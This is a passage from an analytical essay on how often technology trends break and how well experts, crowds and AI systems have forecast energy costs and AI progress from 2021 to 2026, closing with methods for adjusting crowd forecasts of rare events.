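Most technology forecasts concern quantities, such as the cost of solar power in ten years. A forecaster can badly underestimate progress by missing a break in a trend or by failing to extend a trend that continued. To judge which mistake is more likely, we need to know roughly how often trends break.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for historical jumps using its researchers' knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each candidate, it chose measures with enough historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and checked every data point against the earlier trend. The 38 trends came from about 21 areas.

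| Size of jump, in years of earlier progress | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| More than 10 years, and clearly off the earlier trend | 20 | 16 |
| More than 100 years, and clearly off the earlier trend | 14 | 12 |

Only ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, because one event can affect several measures.

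One of the ten was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Passenger ships had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when two British airmen crossed in around 16 hours, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. For military cargo, this was a jump of 351 years. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that aeroplanes had been improving for years but could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could have crossed at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Someone tracking both the range of aeroplanes and the speed of ships could therefore have seen the jump coming.

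The jump in superconductors was much harder to foresee. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year, and in 1986 it was not far above 30 kelvins. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that worked above 90 kelvins, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the old rate. Physicists had taken the standard theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins, so in 1985 they would probably have made a worse forecast than someone who extended the trend. After the jump, the record began to rise by 5.7 kelvins a year.

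AI Impacts got its rate of 0.1% per trend per year, or about 1% per decade, by dividing the number of large, clear jumps in each trend by the years of data, then averaging across trends. At that rate, a single technology would have such a jump about once in a thousand years, while a group of 500 would have one about every two years. People who read technology news follow many technologies at once, which may be why jumps seem more common than they are in any given field.

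The 0.1% estimate could be wrong by a large factor. Pooling the years of all the trends gives 0.02%, but that figure depends mostly on thousands of years of sparse ancient data. Counting every jump of more than ten years, clear or not, would increase the number of jumps sixfold. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to jump, so it calls its results a loose upper bound for similar technologies. However, it studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

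Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Only two were in measures of how well a product did its job, and neither was larger than 100 years. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of around 400 years, but its owners apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money on it for years. A jump in a technical record is therefore weak evidence of a jump in usefulness, and forecasts of economic effects should probably start below 0.1%.

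### Solar power and the trend that forecasters didn't extend

The survey doesn't include forecasts made before each jump, so it can't show whether experts underpredict jumps. Energy costs provide a better test because many people have published forecasts of them.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that build computer models of the economy, energy use and climate. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year.

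Solar power had been getting cheaper by roughly 10% a year for decades, so we can compare the projections with a simple extension of that trend:

| | Yearly fall | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Upper limit of all the projections | 6% | 54 |
| Long-run trend | about 10% | 35 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 |

The average projection was almost four times too high, while extending the trend would have given a figure less than twice too high. In proportional terms, extrapolation would have removed more than half of the error. (The split is rough, because the long-run trend is for the cost of solar electricity and the other figures are for the cost of building the systems.)

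The rest of the error came from a real but modest speed-up. Ten years of 15% annual falls equal about 15 years of 10% falls, so solar power gradually gained about five years on its old trend over a decade. That is well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires to count a jump. Measured against the average projection, the same decade would look like a jump of more than fifty years. Some apparent trend breaks are therefore ordinary progress compared with a bad forecast.

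The modelling teams got such low figures partly because many of their models set a minimum cost for solar power. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums. The teams described their results as projections under assumed policies, not as forecasts. Still, these models inform global climate policy. All 2,905 figures erred in the same direction, so no way of pooling them would have helped.

Simple statistical rules did much better. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If that percentage is 20%, three doublings cut the cost by almost half. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Way and colleagues describe tests of a version that also gives ranges, in which the errors were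 about as large as the method predicted. Those tests covered roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead using only earlier data. But forecasting with Wright's law also requires guessing future production, and Way and colleagues' own checks on solar and wind power used actual production figures instead.

Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. A cost forecast should therefore start with the long-run record of the particular technology.

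### Did the outcomes fall inside the experts' ranges?

Forecasts of energy technology costs have often been wrong, usually because they were too high. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared structured surveys of experts with four statistical models that extend past trends. They checked forecasts from various earlier years against actual costs in 2019. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two devices for making hydrogen from water (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*).

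The experts' ranges sometimes contained the 2019 cost, but the models' 90% ranges did so much more often. The median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. The exception was probably nuclear power.

Models that extended past trends were also too pessimistic, so failure to extrapolate explains only part of the experts' error. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by new policies and social and market forces. If so, the six technologies provide closer to one or two independent tests than six.

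Wind power is the clearest case of a real speed-up. In a 2015 survey, the experts' best guess was that costs would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030, according to Berkeley Lab, the US laboratory that led the work. They also gave a low-cost case, with a 10% chance that costs would fall below it. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) found that onshore wind costs fell by 28% to 36% between 2014 and 2019, and offshore costs by 28% to 49%. In five years, both had fallen about as far as the experts expected by 2030, or further, and both were below the typical expert's low-cost case.

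Costs should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low-cost case one time in ten. The costs of the two kinds of wind power also fell for many of the same reasons, including cheap loans, cheaper steel and a switch to auctions in which developers competed on price. The survey is therefore only moderate evidence that the experts' ranges were too narrow. Wiser and colleagues told the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and steel prices, but allowing for these would have closed only a small part of the gap.

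Extrapolating the historical trend would also have underpredicted the fall in onshore wind costs. Onshore wind had historically become 10% to 20% cheaper with each doubling of capacity, and the experts' median forecast was in line with that. From 2014 to 2019, it became 35% to 46% cheaper per doubling. For offshore wind, extrapolation would have been less accurate than the experts, because some studies showed costs rising from 2000 to 2014. The experts correctly predicted that this trend would reverse, but not how fast costs would then fall.

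The forecasters who did best in 2015 were more optimistic about costs and left a wider gap between their median and low-cost cases. The 140 experts whom Wiser and colleagues surveyed in 2020 started from the lower costs but assumed a return to roughly the old pace, 13% per doubling for onshore wind. We can't yet say whether that was too cautious. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) reports that projections often still underestimate how steeply wind costs are declining, but that offshore costs remain volatile.

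Forecasters of space launch costs must now also choose between an old trend and a faster recent one. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) found that launch costs closely follow Wright's law, but that the rate of improvement has probably increased since 2010. Its central forecast is that costs will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040 if the amount launched keeps growing at the 2010–2025 rate of 13.3% a year.

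Asking experts about a technology's characteristics instead of its costs may help. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost decline. For solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

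### When the change was smaller than people expected

Forecasters also predict breakthroughs that are slow to arrive. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged the magazine *MIT Technology Review*'s forecasts of breakthrough technologies to be poor, probably because the magazine looked for scientific advances, while many important technologies came from decades of rapid improvement in components such as computer chips. Participants in a large 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

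A magazine's list of breakthroughs is likely to be too optimistic, because editors look for exciting technologies. A fairer test would ask a crowd to forecast a set of trends, some of which will break and some of which won't. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this on the forecasting site Foretell. It compared the crowd's forecasts for 16 quantities related to technology and security with statistical projections of their past trends.

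To compare different quantities, CSET divided each departure from the projection by the width of the projection's 95% range. For example, the projection for trade between the United States and China in 2020 was $635 billion, with a range $151 billion wide. The crowd expected $510 billion, a departure of −0.8, and the outcome was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5. The crowd correctly expected trade to fall below the projection but overestimated the shortfall by 0.3.

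Over all 16 quantities, the crowd's average error was 0.34, compared with 0.56 for the projection. The crowd was clearly better on eight, the projection was better on three, and they roughly tied on five. If outcomes followed a bell curve and the 95% ranges were right, the projection's average error would be about 0.2. The pandemic may partly explain the projection's large error, since one of the two largest departures was in the share of software jobs that allowed remote work.

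The crowd's worst misses included both straying too far from the projected trend and sticking too closely to it. The crowd expected the Pentagon's spending on AI contracts and grants to rise well above the trend, but spending came in below it. It expected investment in facial recognition companies, and media controversy about the technology, to stay on trend, but both fell sharply. CSET found no general tendency toward either error.

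Sixteen questions are too few to rule out a moderate bias in either direction. Some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so a few forecasters may have seen early data. CSET checked earlier forecasts for the questions where this seemed most likely, and the results barely changed.

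## Forecasts of AI progress, 2021 to 2026

Most forecasts of AI progress since 2021 have been too low, as the projections for solar power were. Many of the AI forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests with cash prizes. A year later, the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was far above the forecast.

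A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, checked forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. The researcher found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the others experts in one of the subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that came about:

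| Result by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts may have done better than the superforecasters on AI because they expected their own field to move fast, rather than because they understood it better. The same expectation would make experts less accurate in a slow field. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of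 the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, and may have been slightly better than a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a simple extension of the current trend. That comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so it doesn't prove that extending trends would have predicted the AI scores.

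### A survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The respondents were not a cross-section of forecasters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that most were early in their careers and that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

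| Question for the end of 2025 | Known at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
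| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but the survey's timing helped. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Forecasters who answered after the announcement had already seen more than half of the rise they were forecasting.

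The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents focused on how hard the tasks were and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep high scores quiet, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. Forecasts for SWE-bench were too high. Respondents thought that companies would train hard for it and that scores would rise quickly to about 90%, but scores stopped rising before then.

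The largest miss was on revenue, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated baseline. The $4.7 billion they saw relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated figure thus explains roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed two- or threefold growth, in line with the recent past.

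These respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other group, so a general attachment to the status quo can't explain their error on revenue. They also expected far more public concern about AI than there was. Those who expected human-level machines before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

### The expert panel

The largest continuing source of AI forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of roughly monthly surveys,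 plus prizes for accuracy. For most quantities, they give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Experts who volunteered may differ from those who declined. Of the experts who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 14% of the people invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the results hardly changed. Superforecasters and the different kinds of expert also gave similar forecasts, so the choice of panel probably doesn't explain much of what follows.

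| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

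The FrontierMath score comes from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a member of the panel, compared many people's forecasts with 18 months of progress. His own forecasts were also too low.

On FrontierMath, a crude extension of the trend would have done much better than the panel. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 19% in mid-2025, when the experts answered. Because scores can't exceed 100%, it makes sense to measure progress in logits, the scale used earlier for recalibration. The score rose 2.4 logits in about seven and a half months. At that rate it would have reached 75% around March 2026 and 94% around August 2026. The median expert expected the next 2.5 logits, from 19% to 75%, to take more than five years.

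A trend line through only two points is unreliable, though, and this one would have been too high at first. It gives about 58% for the end of 2025, when the score was about 40%. The test has also changed since the experts answered. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the old answer key marked some correct solutions wrong, part of the later rise comes from the corrections.

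LiveCodeBench Pro gives weaker evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast within weeks by solving a third of one quarter's problems. That was five of 15, according to a note beneath the post. No earlier model had solved more than one, but the top four had together solved three different problems, so some of them might have scored higher with a little luck. The question also counts the best score by any model, which pushes the answer up when scores are noisy. Even so, the forecast was too low. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, well above the median expert's forecast for 2030.

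The task-length forecasts use a measure from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that this figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a task length of 3 hours 6 minutes.

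The experts' answers to two questions in that survey are hard to reconcile. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight-hour tasks around September 2027, but the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which this was as likely as not. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. The experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow sharply, which is possible, but nothing in their medians for 2026 suggested a slowdown.

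Events in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but not that it was too high. The overtaken forecasts are therefore a biased sample, as Lehmann's early-closing Metaculus questions were. The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench results are weak evidence of how many of the panel's other forecasts for 2030 are too low.

### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of a sudden event. According to Todd, the median estimate in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of those problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier followed in November.

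Here are the forecasts that people made along the way:

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Chance that AI solves a Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2025 | 73 people on Metaculus | 1% before July 2025 |
| July 2025 | Traders on a play-money market | 31% between 2025 and 2029 |
| August–September 2025 | 277 experts on the LEAP panel | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| June 2026 | 17 people on Metaculus | 26.5% before 2030 |
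| Summer 2026 | Top human and AI forecasters | 5% in 2026 |

The last forecast comes from *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), and the play-money forecast comes from *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*. The 1% forecast is the median on clearthis and Caracoa's question, described earlier.

A median estimate of 2054 and a 5% chance for 2026 are closer than they seem. If the chance were the same every year, a median 30 years away would mean about 2.3% a year, or 4.5% by the end of 2026. The researchers probably thought the early years less likely than later ones, so their real figure would have been lower. Still, saying they were wrong by 28 years is misleading, and a single event is weak evidence against a 5% forecast. The proof in November isn't a separate surprise, because a method that can solve one famous problem is much more likely to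 solve another.

The panel's forecasts also depend on the rules for awarding the prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires a two-year wait after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him to give only 2% for 2027, although he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Under the same rule, a solution from September 2026 can't count before late 2028, so the panel's 10% for 2027 will probably be scored as slightly too high. Even the 2030 question, to which the panel gave 20%, may resolve as "no", since the institute took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution. The Metaculus question is stricter in a different way, because it requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

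Some people did give higher odds for good reasons. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the arguments on both sides. Experts with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were within about a year and a half of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. They also pointed to fast progress on mathematical benchmarks. Experts with low forecasts replied that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several doubted that current kinds of AI could come up with the new ideas required.

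The base rate of one in 25 years deserved little weight, because it was based on what human mathematicians had done and the question was about a new kind of solver. The objection about new ideas was more serious. Todd, who gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, writes that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though a rival company did it first. But company leaders make many bold predictions, and Todd finds that over these 18 months they were the main group that was too optimistic, if only slightly.

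A quarter of the panel's experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Pooling the forecasts into the published median of 20% hid this disagreement. The mean would probably have been higher, although the quartiles alone aren't enough to check this.

### Dangerous abilities in biology

Forecasters also misjudged what AI could do in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters how AI might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. They thought that recent AI abilities could raise the risk two- to fivefold. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach one critical threshold of ability until 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

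The AI Digest respondents made a related error. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did so. Under OpenAI's rules, a model could be rated "high" if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give real help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and they were right, according to Epoch AI, but they gave too little thought to the second.

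The respondents did better on two other ratings. They gave a 60% chance to a rise from "low" to "medium" for cybersecurity and 65% to the same rise for models' ability to act on their own, and both happened. The three forecasts add up to 1.55 expected events, and three occurred. Three linked questions are weak evidence, particularly since OpenAI sets its own ratings and may be more or less cautious in doing so.

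Forecasting an AI ability five years too late is a large error, but it doesn't clearly show that people failed to foresee a sudden change. A forecaster who expects models to cross a threshold in 2030, when they are about to cross it, may not know what current models can do. That more closely resembles the error in Metaculus forecasts of American politics that gave low odds to events that had already happened. Forecasters would have avoided much of the error by testing the best available model first.

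### Do AI forecasting systems make the same mistake?

AI systems now forecast many ordinary questions about as well as the best human forecasters. The main comparison is ForecastBench, on which AI systems and humans estimate the chance of future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

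The superforecasters in that comparison last made predictions in 2024, and the institute uses statistical extrapolation to cover the period since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this forcefully, though the firm sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. Another objection is that the systems see the market price on questions taken from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had scored worse than that price, and that none had reliably beaten it.

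*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a set of AI systems on 99 Metaculus questions that both answered between January and April 2026. The pooled forecast of the best AI systems scored 1.25 points below the professionals' pooled forecast, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The gap had been 20 points in the previous comparison, in spring 2025. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, so pooling several systems accounts for part of the near-tie.

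None of this tests whether the systems foresee abrupt progress in AI, and there is reason to doubt it. Alexander writes that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI every year, and the 5% for a Millennium problem in 2026 came from both. The standard instructions that Metaculus gives to its own AI systems may push in this direction. They tell the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most questions on the site, which is probably why it is there. (The leading systems in the contest came from other developers, who may use different instructions.)

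Some evidence also suggests that AI models are unsure how fast AI will improve. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, a 2026 paper, asked leading models to predict benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. All of them expected gains, but the size of those gains varied widely. The predictions varied most for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with tool use allowed.

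An AI system that starts from the market price and then leans towards no change will tend to agree with the crowd. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and such a system gives 4%, the agreement is little evidence that the crowd is right. It would be stronger evidence if the system had not seen the crowd's forecast.

### Three kinds of miss

A forecast can be too low because people failed to extend a steady trend, because the trend sped up, or because progress jumped. Only misses caused by a jump fit the claim that crowds fail to predict sudden change. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what extending the data available at the time would have predicted.

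*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of general AI ability. Extending its trend in September 2024 would have produced slightly low forecasts, because progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The trend became only a little steeper, with no great leap. Todd also blames the steeper trend for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would last, and he often forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one.

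| Forecast that was too low | Most likely kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores, forecast in 2022 | Unclear, perhaps a trend not extended | The failure of the 2021 forecasts on MATH was already public |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | A trend that sped up | Reasoning models came after the forecast |
| Cybench, 2025 | A trend not extended | Epoch AI's reading of the explanations |
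| OSWorld, 2025 | Unclear | The miss was modest and there is no fitted trend |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | A trend that sped up | 4.8-fold growth, after two- or threefold |
| FrontierMath by 2030 | A trend not extended | Two earlier scores pointed to 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Possibly a jump | One to five problems with a single model, on a test of 15 |
| Biology threshold by 2030 | A trend not extended | Models had the ability, or nearly had it, already |
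| Millennium problem in 2026 | Probably a trend that sped up | Benchmarks and lesser open problems fell at about the same time |

The METR forecast isn't in the table because the year has not ended. The May result was still more than double the previous one, an increase that would take about seven months at the pace the experts implied.

AI Impacts counts a change as a jump only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, so none of these would qualify. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is more than a hundred-thousand-fold increase, which no plausible new model would produce. A looser standard might count the one-day rise on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3. The forecasts to judge would be those that survey respondents made before the announcement, but the published median combines them with forecasts made afterward.

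The mathematical discoveries are the hardest to classify as either a sudden jump or a continuation of the trend. Nobody has a scale for the difficulty of unsolved problems, so we can't calculate how far the September result was above the trend. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. If AI's ability had been rising steadily or slightly faster, it could have passed the level of many such problems within a short time, just as steadily improving chess programs passed the world champion. The evidence is also consistent with a sudden jump.

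### How much the misses prove

Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI. One argument for their view is that the misses are not independent. Benchmark scores, revenue and mathematical results all rise when models improve, and since late 2024 models have improved partly because of a single innovation. If the errors of 12 AI forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, then by the formula given earlier for linked questions, the forecasts carry only as much information as 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent questions. Even two independent misses would fall in the same direction by luck half the time.

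If the percentages in the first table are the chances superforecasters gave to scores at least that high, all three benchmark scores in the 2022 tournament landed in roughly the top fifth of their forecast distributions. A calibrated forecaster would see this about once in 120 cases if the questions were independent, but about once in five if one cause drove all three scores.

Forecasts were too low on MATH in 2021, on several benchmarks in 2022 and on the LEAP questions in 2025, and this repetition makes luck a less convincing explanation. Forecasters could have learned from each round before the next, and some did. Todd writes that he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who followed the field closely, predicted two of five benchmarks almost exactly and overestimated a third. It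 does not seem inevitable that crowds will underpredict AI progress.

Nearly all forecasters also look too cautious when progress accelerates, and AI has had no long slowdown since 2021 that could have made them look too bold. Some effects of AI have not exceeded forecasts, however. Todd notes that he and most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and that there has been none.

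The panel's questions about the end of 2026 will soon provide a somewhat better check, because they will be resolved whether the forecasts were too low or too high. One forecast already looks likely to be too low. According to Todd's article, the superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

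## How to adjust a crowd forecast of a sudden event

The right correction depends on the crowd. Cheap contracts on prediction markets have mostly been slightly overpriced, while forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. The six steps below help determine whether a particular forecast is probably too high or too low. Readers can first calculate how likely the event would have to be to change a decision. If that threshold is 20% and the crowd's forecast is 1%, adjusting the forecast is probably a waste of time.

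### Step 1: get the individual forecasts

A published median of 1% could come from ten people who all forecast 1%, or from nine who forecast 1% and one who forecasts 30%. The individual forecasts, with their dates, show which is the case. If a platform won't release them, the mean and a histogram are the best substitutes.

Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, looked for dissenting minorities automatically, using the skewness (lopsidedness) of the forecasts:

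logit(adjusted) = a + b × logit(mean) + c × ∛(excess skewness)

Excess skewness is the skewness left after subtracting that of a standard smooth curve with the same mean and spread. Past questions determine c, which is positive if minorities have tended to be right and negative if they have tended to be wrong. The method beat common pooling rules on a large set of geopolitical and general-knowledge questions.

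The skewness comparison can go wrong near zero. Nine forecasts of 1% and one of 30% have a skewness of 2.7, but the comparison curve gives 3.6. The excess is −0.9, which wrongly suggests that the minority is below the majority. For rare events, reading the individual forecasts and the dissenter's reasons is safer. If the reasons don't match the number, the dissenter may have mistyped it or misread the question.

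### Step 2: find out whether the forecasters know different things

Averaging probabilities tends to work better when forecasters share the same information, while averaging log odds tends to work better when their sources are independent (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025, *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*). Often nobody knows which case applies, so Frongillo and colleagues propose asking one forecaster to predict what another will say.

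Suppose Ann and Ben estimate a quantity that is the sum of three clues, each zero on average. Both see a clue worth 2. Ann also sees a private clue worth 3, so she answers 5. Ben's private clue is worth −1, so he answers 1. If we ask Ann to predict Ben's answer, she says 2, because she expects his private clue to be zero. Her prediction equals the shared clue, so we can subtract it from each answer to find the private clues. The three clues add up to 4, while the plain average of the answers is 3.

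The same question would help with the three coup analysts, who each forecast 9.3% after seeing a warning sign. If they had all read the same report, each would expect the others to say 9.3%. If an analyst knew that a colleague watched for a separate sign, she would expect the colleague's forecast to be about 2.2% on average, because the colleague probably hadn't seen that sign. We should raise the pooled forecast far above 9.3% only if the signs are separate.

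Someone who can't question the forecasters has to rely on their comments and on past results. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared pooling rules on 899 Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight. Lower scores are better:

| Pooling rule | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.381 |
| Mean of log odds | 0.370 |
| Mean of log odds, extremized from 50% | 0.351 |
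| Mean of log odds, extremized from 36% | 0.340 |

Of these questions, 36% resolved yes, so the last rule used the right base rate, but Sevilla knew that rate only after the questions had resolved. The extremizing factor was about 1.7 for large crowds. Eric Neyman, who helped develop the underlying theory, suggests in a comment that the factor should be smaller when forecasters agree closely, since they probably share more information. That is a sensible default, but the three analysts agree perfectly and their combined forecast needs a factor of 3. The test is weak evidence about 1% events, because more than a third of its events happened.

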